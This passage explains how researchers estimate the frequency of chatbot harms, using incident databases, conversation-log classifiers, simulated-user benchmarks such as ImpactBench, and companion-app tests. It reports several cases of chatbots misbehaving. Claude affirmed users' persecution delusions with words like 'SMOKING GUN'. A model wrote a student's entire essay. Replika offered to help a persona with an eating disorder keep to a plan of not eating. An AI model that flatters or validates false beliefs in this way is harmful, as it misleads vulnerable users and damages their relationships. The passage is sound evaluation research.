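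The two explanations from Aquino and colleagues imply different patterns of harm. If the harm comes mainly from shock and stigma, it should fade as the event becomes common, just as unemployment seems to damage wellbeing less where many people are out of work. If it comes mainly from a lack of resources, it may persist or grow as early losses lead to later ones. A university could test this by following students after an accusation, recording their distress and their later grades separately, and comparing those who had help with an appeal with those who did not.

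## Estimating how often a harm occurs

Disruptive events can reveal that a harm exists. A company deciding what to fix first, or a regulator deciding whether to act, also needs to know how common it is:

rate = cases of harm ÷ people, conversations or messages that could have involved it

News reports, court records and complaints identify some cases of harm but not the total number of users, which is needed to calculate a rate. Companies know how many people use their chatbots and have records of the conversations, but they can rarely tell from a conversation what happened to the user afterwards. As a result, published figures tend to be either counts of harms with no rate or rates of something short of harm.

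### Incident databases and press reports

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of events in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did. Each entry has a title, a date, a short description and links to reports of the event, mostly news stories. It also names the system's alleged developers and deployers and the people allegedly harmed. An entry on Brian Hood, for example, would name OpenAI as developer and deployer and Hood as the person harmed, and would link to coverage of the false claim that he had been convicted of bribery.

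The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an incident monitor that relies more on automation. Software collects news articles, groups those about the same event, and labels each event by features such as industry, type of harm and severity. The monitor separates incidents, in which harm occurred, from hazards, in which it could have.

An evaluator can use both to learn what kinds of harm exist and to find cases worth studying closely. Counting the entries is another matter, because the count depends on press attention as well as on harm. In this invented example, the harm halves and the number of entries rises fivefold:

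| | Users | People harmed | Share of cases that reach the database | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1,000,000 | 200 | 1% | 2 |
| Second year | 1,000,000 | 100 | 10% | 10 |

Press coverage also favours the worst outcomes. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) collected 71 news articles about 36 cases in which someone had a mental health crisis after using a chatbot. Of the 61 articles with complete information on severity, 35 (57.4%) concerned a death by suicide. The main evidence was chat logs or screenshots in 34 of the 61, and police or medical documents in only one.

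The news reports do not show that most chatbot-related crises end in death. The search terms included "suicide", "psychosis" and "self harm", so milder problems had little chance of appearing. The percentages must also count articles rather than cases, since there were only 36 separate cases, so a death that several newspapers covered counts several times. The same caution applies to the finding that 19 of 21 reports about minors involved a death, compared with 17 of 35 about adults. Journalists may be more likely to write about a teenager who died than one who recovered. Chung and colleagues did not try to verify the cases or estimate a rate, and they note that nobody could calculate one from such data.

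Clinicians' collections have the same limitation. A 2025 review in Psychiatric Times gathered reported harms from academic databases, news media and technology journalism. It describes this evidence as "necessarily anecdotal" because nobody had monitored the harms systematically.

By October 2026 the headlines had become more confident. The full headline of Dupré (2026), *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing to Billions*, says that chatbots "appear to be causing" serious psychological harm. The article reports on a paper in JMIR Mental Health by researchers at Northeastern University London and King's College London. As Dupré describes it, the paper draws on existing research to link emotional relationships with chatbots to addiction-like attachment, worse symptoms, harmful advice and self-harm, and also mentions possible benefits such as a short-term reduction in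 loneliness. A review of this kind can show that a concern recurs across many studies, but the number of studies doesn't measure how many users are affected. For example, *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* counts nine articles that mention a risk of emotional dependence, a number that reflects what researchers chose to write about.

### Users' own accounts

Online forums include people whose problems would never make the news. Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026), in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, studied posts from 2023 to 2025 in two communities on the discussion site Reddit: r/AIDangers, which mostly discusses the wider risks of AI, and r/ChatbotAddiction, where people describe compulsive use and attempts to stop. Language models helped to develop 14 themes and gave each post one main theme. The researchers then grouped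 the themes into five broader dimensions:

| Dimension | Posts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Self-regulation difficulties (dependency, relapse, coping, mental health harms) | 457 | 38.57% |
| Social influence and the spread of fears about risk | 244 | 20.6% |
| Technical risk and psychological recovery | 188 | 15.9% |
| Autonomy and sense of control | 166 | 14.01% |
| Making sense of AI | 130 | 10.98% |

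The 38.57% is a share of forum posts, not an estimate of how many chatbot users struggle to control their use. One of the two forums exists for people who think they have this problem, so the figure depends on how many posts the researchers took from each. The counts are also hard to interpret because they add up to 1,185 posts, while the paper describes a dataset of 2,428. Zhu and colleagues say that the study does not establish how common clinical problems are or what causes them, and that Reddit may overrepresent extreme experiences.

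The accounts are more useful for discovering what to measure. Some users described grief or a sense of manipulation after an update changed a chatbot they had grown attached to. One user had exchanged almost 13,000 messages with the same bot. An evaluator who tests one version of a model at a time would not think to look for harm caused by replacing that version.

Neuroscience News reports that a separate study of 334 Reddit posts by people who felt addicted to chatbots, or feared they might be, found three main patterns: role play in fantasy worlds, emotional attachment, and an endless loop of questions and answers. A questionnaire about companionship would miss the question-and-answer pattern.

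### How conversation-log analysis works

To get a denominator, an evaluator can look for a pattern in a random sample of all conversations. Reading enough of them by hand is impractical. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group at OpenAI that could not keep up with the disturbing content among millions of ChatGPT messages. In conversation-log analysis, a language model classifies real conversations so that researchers can estimate how often the pattern occurs.

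*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest published study of how often chatbots harm users' judgement. It covers about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic.

One study examined whether chatbots disempower people, meaning that they leave people less able to see their situation accurately and act on their own values. Its example is a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince this person that the forest is degraded scrubland, pressure them into ranking economic needs above the environment when they don't really believe that, or draft a public comment that misstates their position. Losing a skill counts only if the person needed it to see their situation accurately or act on their values, so someone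 who can no longer navigate by the stars because they have GPS is not disempowered.

A transcript rarely reveals what a person's values are. Sharma and colleagues therefore measured disempowerment potential, which is the potential of a conversation to distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. It has three kinds:

| Kind | What the classifier looks for | Example of a severe case |
|---|---|---|
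| Reality distortion potential | The chatbot could lead the user to false beliefs | The chatbot confirms a delusion about a government plot |
| Value judgment distortion potential | The user leaves moral judgments to the chatbot | The user trusts only the chatbot's ethical guidance |
| Action distortion potential | The user hands over decisions or actions that involve their values | The user does this for many decisions across several areas of life |

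They also looked for four amplifying factors, which are not disempowering in themselves but might make it more likely:

- authority projection, in which the user treats the chatbot as a superior whose guidance is final
- attachment, such as treating the chatbot as a romantic partner
- reliance and dependency, in which the user has trouble getting through the day without the chatbot
- vulnerability, such as a mental health crisis or social isolation

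The researchers used Clio, an Anthropic tool for studying conversations while protecting users' privacy. Their analysis had four stages:

1. **Screening.** A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed conversations with little bearing on the subject, such as purely technical tasks, and those in which the user had malicious aims. It kept 110,233 of 1,499,397 conversations, or 7.35%.
2. **Classification.** A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of potential and each amplifying factor. If the potential was moderate or severe, the model also looked for signs that the distortion had actually happened, such as a user who regretted sending a message the chatbot had written. The researchers call this actualised disempowerment.
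3. **Summary.** Opus 4.5 wrote a short description of what the user and the chatbot had done.
4. **Clustering.** Software grouped similar descriptions, and a language model summarised each group. The summaries include illustrative phrases but no long quotations from users.

Nobody read the raw transcripts in this sample. The researchers worked from the ratings and the group summaries.

The classifier's written instructions matter as much as the software because they determine what counts as a case. The instructions for reality distortion exclude role play that the user knows is fictional, coding errors, and bad advice on subjective matters. They treat a confident claim about what another person secretly feels as a possible distortion, and they call for more severe ratings when the stakes are high. They allow a tarot reading as a prompt for reflection, but not when the chatbot presents the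 cards as a reliable guide to an investment.

### The rates in Claude conversations

Sharma and colleagues reported these rates:

| Finding | Share of all conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe vulnerability | About 1 in 300 |
| Severe reality distortion potential | 0.076% |
| Severe value judgment or action distortion potential | Each at least 0.01%, and below 0.076% |
| Actualised reality distortion | 0.048% |
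| Actualised action distortion | 0.018% |
| Actualised value judgment distortion | None detected |

The rate varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, compared with roughly 5% on healthcare and wellness and under 1% on software development. Software made up about 40% of the traffic, which lowers the overall average. A company that wanted to reduce the problem would therefore learn more from the rate for relationships and lifestyle than from the overall average.

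The 8% and the 0.076% are not directly comparable, because the 8% includes moderate cases and all three kinds of potential. The severity threshold also changes which kind looks most common. Reality distortion potential was the most common kind at the severe level, but the researchers' groups of moderate and severe cases contained 13,172 conversations with action distortion potential and 7,200 with reality distortion potential.

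The classifier looked for actualised distortion in moderate as well as severe conversations, so dividing 0.048% by 0.076% does not give the share of severe conversations that distorted someone's beliefs. In a sample of 1.5 million, 0.048% is about 720 conversations. If the 7,200 grouped conversations are all the moderate and severe cases, about one in ten contained a sign that the user had adopted a distorted belief.

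Small percentages can still mean many conversations. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day:

100,000,000 × 0.00076 = 76,000 conversations a day with severe reality distortion potential

Sharma and colleagues give this figure as an illustration. It depends on another chatbot's users and replies resembling Claude's, though the researchers expect rates to vary substantially between providers. It also counts conversations, not people, so someone who returns ten times with the same delusion may be counted ten times.

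#### Validation more than fabrication

In conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion potential, the most common mechanism was sycophantic validation, in which the chatbot endorsed what the user already believed. The second most common was false precision, such as a confident prediction about something nobody could know. Outright fabrication was rare. In one group of severe cases, users described ordinary events, such as technical glitches or social media activity, as proof that relatives or intelligence services were persecuting them. Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN".

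Users usually asked for confirmation, received it and built on it, and in most of these conversations the distortion grew over time. With value judgments and actions, the pattern was more often stable, and users repeatedly asked for verdicts on the same partner or for more messages to send.

This finding affects which tests an evaluator should choose. Because a hallucination test starts with a neutral question, it would detect a chatbot that invents a conspiracy more easily than one that agrees with a user who already believes in one. However, the estimate of each mechanism's frequency is rough because Opus 4.5 coded the group descriptions rather than individual conversations. If a description mentioned validation, every conversation in that group was counted as containing it.

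#### User ratings and the trend over time

Sharma and colleagues also classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds, conversations with moderate or severe potential received an above-average share of thumbs up. The share was also above average for conversations with actualised reality distortion, which suggests that people did not notice the distortion. It was well below average for conversations with actualised action distortion, partly because regret is often one of the signs of it.

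OpenAI's trouble with GPT-4o had already shown that ratings can reward sycophancy. The Claude data suggest that the conflict between what users like and what serves them also arises when people ask a chatbot to judge their partner or write their messages. But users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more cautious reply. A person in distress might give a thumbs up because the chatbot was kind, despite the distortion.

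The researchers tested whether a preference model, a program that scores replies during training, has the same bias. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, generated 32 replies to each, and selected the reply the preference model scored highest. The selected replies were disempowering about as often as the replies in general, so the preference model did not correct the problem, though it also did not amplify it as raw ratings might.

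In the rated conversations, moderate and severe potential became more common over the year, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The people who leave ratings may have changed, so this does not prove that Claude became more harmful. Suppose 1,000 users each rate a conversation one year, 600 of them to complain about basic errors, and 10 of the 1,000 conversations are distorting. The next year the model makes fewer errors, and only 100 users complain about them. If nothing else changes, there are 500 ratings and still 10 distorting conversations, so the rate has doubled from 1% to 2%.

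Sharma and colleagues consider this explanation and the possibility that users had become more willing to discuss personal problems. The rise also appeared within high-risk subjects such as relationships, so a shift in subjects cannot fully explain it. The researchers could not attribute the rise to any one cause.

### False alarms when the harm is rare

As with the essay detectors, a classifier that labels nearly every conversation correctly can still be wrong about most of those it flags if the harm is rare.

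Take an invented classifier with a sensitivity of 90%, meaning it finds 90% of severe conversations, and a specificity of 99.9%, meaning it correctly clears 99.9% of the rest. If 0.076% of one million conversations are truly severe, the results are:

| | Severe | Not severe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 684 | 999 | 1,683 |
| Not flagged | 76 | 998,241 | 998,317 |
| Total | 760 | 999,240 | 1,000,000 |

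About 59% of the flags are false alarms. An evaluator who reported the share of flagged conversations as the rate of harm would publish 0.168%, more than twice the true rate.

Sharma and colleagues' classifier must have done better than this. If it had wrongly flagged 0.1% of ordinary conversations, it would have reported a rate of about 0.1% even if there were no severe cases at all, and it reported only 0.076%. But the true rate still depends heavily on how much better it was. An evaluator who knows both error rates can correct the reported figure:

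true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

The false-alarm rate is 100% minus the specificity. With a flagged rate of 0.076% and an assumed sensitivity of 90%, the formula gives:

| Assumed false-alarm rate | True rate | Share of flags that are correct | Severe conversations per 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.084% | 100% | 84,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.073% | 87% | 73,000 |
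| 0.05% | 0.029% | 34% | 29,000 |
| 0.076% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

A difference of four wrong flags in every 10,000 conversations separates an estimate of 73,000 from one of 29,000.

The published validation is not detailed enough to show which of these rows applies. A human labeller rated 50 English-language conversations on the seven scales, for a total of 350 ratings. Opus 4.5 matched the human rating exactly in 74.29% of cases and came within one level in 96.29%. Sharma and colleagues do not report sensitivity or specificity at the severe level. The within-one-level figure is of little help here because it counts "severe" as agreement when the human chose "moderate", an error that would inflate the count of severe cases.

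Fifty conversations would be too few in any case. If a checker reads *n* ordinary conversations and finds no false alarms, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n* (with 95% confidence). For 50 conversations, that limit is 6%. Ruling out a rate above 0.01% would take about 30,000 conversations with no false alarms.

The reported rate implies that the classifier flagged about 1,140 conversations in the sample as severe. It would take less work to check these flags by having people read a random 200 of those conversations and count how many deserve the label. The researchers would need a way to do this without violating users' privacy, and it would not show how many severe conversations the classifier missed.

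The screening stage helps reduce false alarms, because an ordinary conversation is counted as severe only if it passes the screen and the second model then rates it severe. About 1% of the 110,233 conversations that passed the screen were rated severe for reality distortion, so severe cases were much less rare among the conversations the second model rated than in the full sample. But the screen also misses cases. In a test on 5,000 rated conversations, it discarded 11.7% of those that the full classifier rated moderate or severe for at least one kind of potential.

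The evidence for the actualised rates is thinner. The researchers adjusted the instructions until the model agreed with their judgement on a handful of real examples. They argue that a classifier prone to false alarms would have produced many obvious mistakes when it searched the larger dataset. This is a reasonable rough check, but it does not measure the error rate. The 95% confidence interval for actualised reality distortion, 0.045% to 0.052%, is narrow because the sample was so large, but it accounts only for sampling error. The classifier could be wrong by much more. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their results as high-precision estimates.

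### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

OpenAI had published its own estimates for ChatGPT in October 2025, with a model update that it developed with help from more than 170 mental health experts. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* and *OpenAI enhances ChatGPT’s responses to mental health concerns* give the figures. The last column applies them to the 800 million weekly users that the company claimed at the time:

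| Sign in a user's messages | Share of weekly users | Number of users |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The rows should not be added together, since one person may appear in all three.

OpenAI's 0.07% is close to the 0.076% for Claude, but they measure different things. OpenAI counted people who showed signs of a mental health emergency, whatever ChatGPT replied, while Sharma and colleagues counted conversations in which Claude's replies might distort the user's beliefs. Their closest equivalent to OpenAI's figures is the rate of severe vulnerability, about 1 in 300 conversations.

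The choice of unit also changes the percentage. Windows Central reports that signs of psychosis or mania appeared in 0.07% of users but only 0.01% of messages. Both figures can describe the same people. If 10,000 users send a million messages in a week, 0.07% of users is seven people and 0.01% of messages is 100, or about 14 messages each. A company could therefore make the problem look smaller, without saying anything false, by publishing only the percentage of messages.

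The length of the period matters too. OpenAI's weekly figure is compatible with a yearly share of about 0.07%, if the same people show these signs every week, or one that could approach 3.6% (52 × 0.07%), if they are different people each week.

None of these figures is an estimate of harm caused by ChatGPT. The 560,000 figure also doesn't support Windows Central's description of these users as "actively turning to the AI bot for mental health help", since someone can show signs of mania while asking for a business plan. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports a study in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had used it for emotional support or other help with their mental health. Among users with severe psychological distress, the share was almost half. The most distressed users seem the most likely to seek help from chatbots, so some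 distress would appear in the logs even if the chatbot always responded well.

To better estimate harm, an evaluator would need to know how often ChatGPT responded badly to these users. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) says the update reduced responses that fell short of the company's standards by 65–80%. This is a relative change, so it does not show how many poor responses remained. Multiplying the number of distressed users by a failure rate from OpenAI's safety tests would not work either. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* says that the company built those tests around cases its models handled badly, and that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

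### What one transcript cannot show

Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately, but some of the most serious problems may develop over several conversations. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes a minority of users who drift over days or weeks towards delusions or a suicidal crisis, and less obvious harms such as lost sleep and withdrawal from other people. Ten conversations that each look mild could therefore belong to one person who is steadily getting worse.

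The classifier also has only the user's side of a story. Suppose a woman writes that her husband is monitoring her phone, and the chatbot agrees that he is controlling her. The reply may help her if she is right, but it may end a marriage if she is mistaken. The researchers partly avoid this problem by rating how confidently the chatbot makes claims it cannot check. But this means they are measuring unjustified confidence, and some of the beliefs they count as potentially distorted will be true.

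Most harm happens after the conversation ends, and a user who regrets sending a message the chatbot wrote may never return to mention it. Someone who has adopted a false belief usually doesn't know it is false, and most users in the summarised cases of actualised reality distortion still held their belief. For these reasons, Sharma and colleagues think their actualised rates are probably lower bounds. They may not be, because the classifier may also have counted users who were joking, exaggerating or right.

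In one group of conversations, users sent partners and relatives messages that Claude had written or coached, and some users reported being blocked or making a conflict worse. The recipients are indirect users, but the data don't include them, and nobody asked how the messages affected them.

Even with perfect transcripts of every conversation, researchers would have no comparison group, so they could not tell who would have sent an angry message or believed a conspiracy theory without a chatbot's help.

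### Why outsiders cannot repeat the analysis

Sharma and colleagues published the full instructions for their classifiers, so another company could apply the same definitions to its own chatbot. The products could then be compared, provided the companies also used the same classifying model and the same kind of sample. Independent researchers can use the instructions on other conversations, but they cannot check the 0.076% figure because the conversations behind it are private. Anthropic keeps ordinary Claude conversations for only a limited time, so even its own staff may eventually be unable to re-examine the conversations from that week in December.

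A Claude model judged conversations that other Claude models had written. If the models share a blind spot, such as treating a certain kind of flattery as ordinary politeness, the judge may miss the chatbot's fault. Rating the same conversations with another company's model would test this, but Anthropic would have to run that test itself or give outsiders access.

Researchers can instead ask users to donate their transcripts and, with consent, link them to health records or follow-up interviews. They could then learn what happened after the conversation, which the company's logs do not record. However, people who are ashamed of what they told a chatbot, or who believe they can trust only the chatbot, may be among the least likely to volunteer.

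## Testing chatbots on simulated users

Researchers who cannot see a company's conversation logs can generate their own conversations. In a simulated-user test, a language model plays the user over several turns and the evaluator scores the chatbot's replies. Because no real person takes part, the test can cover situations that would be dangerous or unethical to set up with volunteers. But the evaluator also cannot observe changes in anyone's health, beliefs or relationships, and has to infer any effect on people from the text.

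### How the test works

The broadest recent example is ImpactBench, from the MIT Media Lab and partners at several other universities. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, describe a procedure that runs roughly as follows:

1. The evaluator defines one behaviour to look for, called a metric, and states whether it is desirable. An example is inviting a learner to weigh up their options.
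2. A language model writes a scenario and a persona. Here, a learner who is torn between a design course and a programming course asks the chatbot to choose. The scenario also fixes some moves in advance, called anchors. At turn three, for instance, the learner mentions that enrolment closes soon.
3. Another model plays the learner for up to six turns. It adapts to the chatbot's replies but keeps pressing for a direct recommendation.
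4. A judge, which is also a language model, reads the transcript and decides whether the behaviour occurred. A comparison of the two courses would not be enough, because it doesn't invite the learner to reason.
5. Human experts check a sample of the conversations and verdicts.

Anchors make the test more repeatable. When the researchers ran the same scenarios several times with anchors, pairs of conversations differed 6.1% of the time in whether they covered the planned objectives, compared with 18.9% without anchors.

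### What ImpactBench found

ImpactBench has 809 metrics from 26 benchmarks, of which 460 describe desirable behaviour and 349 undesirable behaviour. Each metric has three scenarios, each scenario has a teenage and an adult version, and ten models went through all of them:

809 × 3 × 2 × 10 = 48,540 conversations

The models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the relevant conversations and avoided the undesirable behaviour in 53.1%. The simulated user tries to make the chatbot fail, so neither figure is a rate for ordinary use. Reviewers judged the pressure on the chatbot to be significant or extreme in 61 of 86 sampled conversations. The two sets of metrics also test different behaviours, so the gap between the figures doesn't prove that avoiding harm is harder than helping.

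Results varied widely by subject:

| Subject | Desirable behaviour shown | Undesirable behaviour avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Learning and skill development | 45.9% | 16.3% |
| Agency and purpose | 56.0% | 43.9% |
| Physical health | 72.9% | 34.9% |
| Bias and discrimination | 62.2% | 67.6% |
| Privacy and security | 80.6% | 72.8% |

One conversation illustrates the weakness on learning. A simulated student with a deadline asked Claude Sonnet 5 for a thesis and outline for a psychology paper. The model first asked for the student's own ideas, but under pressure it wrote the entire essay and described it as "ready to paste in". It later refused to invent citations. A hallucination test would score that refusal as a success, but it would not measure whether the model had done the student's work.

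Some low scores may reflect a faulty test. One group of metrics checks whether a chatbot intrudes on the user's own planning, and all ten models failed its tests for undesirable behaviours in all 420 conversations. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues want to audit the scoring rules before they blame the models.

#### How the weights change the ranking

The main results count every conversation equally, so benchmarks with many metrics dominate. A Stanford list of chatbot harms and a child-safety benchmark called KORA supply 183 of the 349 metrics for undesirable behaviour. The researchers also calculated scores that count every benchmark equally, but these give a benchmark with a single metric as much weight as the Stanford list, which has 109.

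The table gives the percentage of conversations in which each model avoided the undesirable behaviour. The last two columns come from two of the 26 benchmarks, Name Bias and User Bias.

| Model | Conversations count equally | Benchmarks count equally | Name Bias | User Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 68.4 | 63.3 | 88 | 60 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.3 | 58.5 | 100 | 58 |
| Grok 4.6 | 64.3 | 58.6 | 92 | 75 |
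| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.6 | 59.3 | 100 | 62 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.8 | 55.9 | 100 | 56 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 50.5 | 47.1 | 92 | 56 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 49.9 | 48.0 | 83 | 62 |
| GLM-5.2 | 39.5 | 34.2 | 54 | 60 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 38.7 | 32.6 | 54 | 58 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 29.8 | 25.8 | 29 | 52 |

When the benchmarks are weighted equally, Luna drops from second to fourth and Claude Sonnet 5 rises from fourth to second. Terra stays first and DeepSeek stays last. The order of the ten models on desirable behaviour does not change. The weights therefore matter most to someone choosing between models with similar scores.

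#### Whether bias and toxicity scores predict the rest

A rank correlation measures how far two rankings agree, from 1 for the same order to 0 for no relation. The first column of scores has a rank correlation of about 0.73 with Name Bias and about 0.41 with User Bias. In the researchers' own analysis, which compared each benchmark with all the others, the median correlation for undesirable behaviour was 0.80 and the lowest was 0.38. The Name Bias correlation is therefore fairly typical, while the User Bias correlation is near the lowest.

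A perfect bias score is also a poor guide to how often a model fails elsewhere. Luna and the two Claude models showed none of the undesirable behaviours in Name Bias, yet they showed undesirable behaviour in 34% to 40% of conversations overall. Terra came first overall but sixth on Name Bias. However, Name Bias included only 24 conversations per model, and Terra was only three failures short of a perfect score.

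For toxicity, the paper compares only two models. The project's website, MIT Media Lab's *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans*, condenses the results into an "AI Nutrition Label" with 14 grades besides the overall one. Some of the grades for Luna and Sonnet are:

| Grade | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Avoids factual hallucination | A− | A− |
| Avoids toxicity | B+ | C |
| Avoids harmful bias and discrimination | B− | B |
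| Avoids sycophancy | B− | B |
| Promotes learning and skill development | F | D− |

Luna does better on toxicity, Sonnet on bias, and they tie on hallucination. Both models do very badly on learning, which a buyer who saw only those three grades would not expect. Two models are too few to establish whether toxicity scores generally rank models in the same order as the other metrics.

### Whether the judge is right

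A panel of 19 outside experts reviewed some of the conversations. The judge agreed with the majority of experts in 83.3% of cases, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.667. Kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce, given how often each of them uses each label:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Rearranging the formula gives the chance agreement that these figures imply:

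chance agreement = (observed agreement − kappa) ÷ (1 − kappa) = (0.833 − 0.667) ÷ (1 − 0.667) ≈ 0.50

The judge and the experts would have agreed about half the time by chance. They actually agreed 83.3% of the time, which is 33 percentage points above chance out of a possible 50, or two-thirds, so kappa is 0.667. If both had passed 90% of conversations, chance agreement would have been 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and the same 83.3% agreement would have given a kappa of only 0.07.

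Several experts rated the same conversation in only 36 cases. If the 83.3% figure comes from those cases (30 of 36), its 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 92%. The 36 conversations cover four metrics from one benchmark and come from an earlier set of models, so they cannot validate all 809 metrics.

Experts also disagreed with one another about whether a chatbot had guided a learner towards their own solution. Pairs of experts gave the same verdict only 44.4% of the time on this metric, compared with at least 70% on the other three. Some reviewers distinguished supporting a learner's reasoning from simply giving step-by-step instructions. ImpactBench's worst results are therefore in an area where experts may not agree on what counts as a pass.

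As in the study of Claude conversations, the judge may miss the same problems as the models it scores. ImpactBench's judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, was also one of the ten models tested. It came second, behind Terra, from the same company. This doesn't prove favouritism. The researchers checked the judge's consistency by rerunning it on the same conversations, but this can't reveal a stable preference, because a judge that always favoured certain models would still score consistently.

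### Vulnerable personas on companion apps

Juneja and Lomidze (2026), in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, tested complete products. They created nine personas. Eight were a man and a woman for each of four conditions (depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress and an eating disorder), and the ninth was a man from the incel community, an online subculture known for hostility to women. A clinical psychologist chose the most suitable descriptions from several written by language models.

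Gemini 2.5 Flash played the personas, and an automated browser sent its messages to Replika, a popular companion app. A checking program scored how well each message fit the persona and sent low-scoring ones back for rewriting. Each persona began with about 40 exchanges of ordinary conversation, because companion apps may behave differently with a new user. The scenarios then introduced topics such as self-harm, drinking or sharing bank details.

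Of Replika's 1,674 replies, 15.2% were harmful. The rate was 62.5% when personas with eating disorders talked about compensating for food they had eaten, and zero in the scenarios specific to anxiety. Most harmful replies sounded kind. When one persona planned to eat nothing the next day, Replika promised to help it stick to the plan. In the same test of another app, Character.ai, 35.7% of replies were harmful.

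GPT-5's labels matched human labels on 86.8% of 250 exchanges. A classifier that called every reply harmless would have matched about 85% of the time, so this result isn't necessarily better than ImpactBench's 83.3%. If the humans, like GPT-5, labelled 15.2% of replies harmful, chance agreement would be 0.152² + 0.848² = 0.742, and kappa would be (0.868 − 0.742) ÷ (1 − 0.742) = 0.49.

The check on the personas was also fairly weak. Gemini filled in standard clinical questionnaires in character, and every persona scored in the severe or clinical range. A model prompted to play a depressed person can give the matching answers without talking the way a depressed person would.

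### Scenarios based on documented harm

Evaluators can also base their scenarios on cases in which people came to harm. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) uses 18 such cases, three each for addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide. For each case, GPT-5 recorded what the chatbot had done and what happened to the person, then wrote five new scenarios for each of 24 combinations of age, gender and income, for a total of 2,160 scenarios.

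GPT-5 also wrote the user's messages in advance, following clinical accounts of how each condition gets worse. Four models replied to them, and GPT-5-mini classified each reply as likely to improve the situation, worsen it or make no difference. It rated about 37% of replies as likely to worsen the situation. Averaged over the six conditions, it rated 86.7% of GPT-5's replies as likely to improve the situation, compared with 25.8% for Sao10K Euryale, a model popular for role play.

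GPT-5's share of helpful replies rose from 76.4% at the first signs of trouble to 93.0% at the fourth stage. This suggests that chatbots may respond worst to early, ambiguous messages, when help could prevent a crisis. An evaluator who tests only explicit statements of suicidal intent would miss this weakness.

The simulated user's messages were fixed, so the user deteriorated however well the chatbot replied. The study therefore cannot show that bad replies would make a user worse, although it can identify them. The scenario given to the judge also indicated how the story was expected to end, which might have made its scoring harsher. GPT-5 came first on a test that it wrote and that a smaller model from the same family scored. Favouritism alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 61 percentage points, but it might explain smaller differences.

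### The consumer product and the programming interface

Most large tests, including ImpactBench, access the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets software send it messages directly. Ordinary users get the whole product, including any system prompt and filters. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this difference matters for conversations about delusions and conspiracy theories.

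The study used 14 opening messages, two models (GPT-4o and GPT-5) and two routes (the API and the ChatGPT website), giving 56 conversations of 20 turns each. Kimi K2, another company's model, played the user. For the website conversations, research assistants copied the messages between the two models by hand. Two people and GPT-5 graded every reply for four harmful behaviours, such as reinforcing a delusion, and four protective ones, such as referring the user to outside help. They rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3.

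GPT-4o's harmful behaviour was nearly twice as intense through the API as on the website, and it referred users to help 40 times as often on the website. GPT-5 behaved more harmfully on the website than through the API, though the difference was smaller. An evaluator therefore cannot apply a standard correction to API results. The API test also exaggerated the improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5. On the website, GPT-4o still showed about three times as much harmful behaviour as GPT-5, but GPT-5 flattered the user almost once per reply.

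Results also changed over time. In tests from August 2025, GPT-5 accessed through the API showed roughly ten times more harmful behaviour than protective behaviour. By early October the proportions had reversed, although the API still listed the model under the same name. A report on a simulated-user test therefore needs to state the model, the test date and how the model was accessed.

The audit gives some reason to trust model judges. Each human grader agreed more closely with GPT-5 than with the other human, and the main findings were the same whoever did the grading. GPT-5 was grading its own responses in half of the conversations, but the human graders also found it less harmful than GPT-4o on the website. With 14 conversations per combination, the study is better evidence that the two routes can differ than of exactly how much they differ.

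### Radicalisation and the Elevate benchmark

The Christchurch Call Foundation works with governments, technology companies and civil society against violent extremism online. It grew out of the response to the 2019 attack in Christchurch, New Zealand, in which a terrorist livestreamed the murder of 51 Muslim worshippers. Its Elevate benchmark tests how chatbots respond to users who may be at risk of radicalisation. By November 2026 its researchers had tested 11 chatbots, according to Jankowicz (2026), in *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?*

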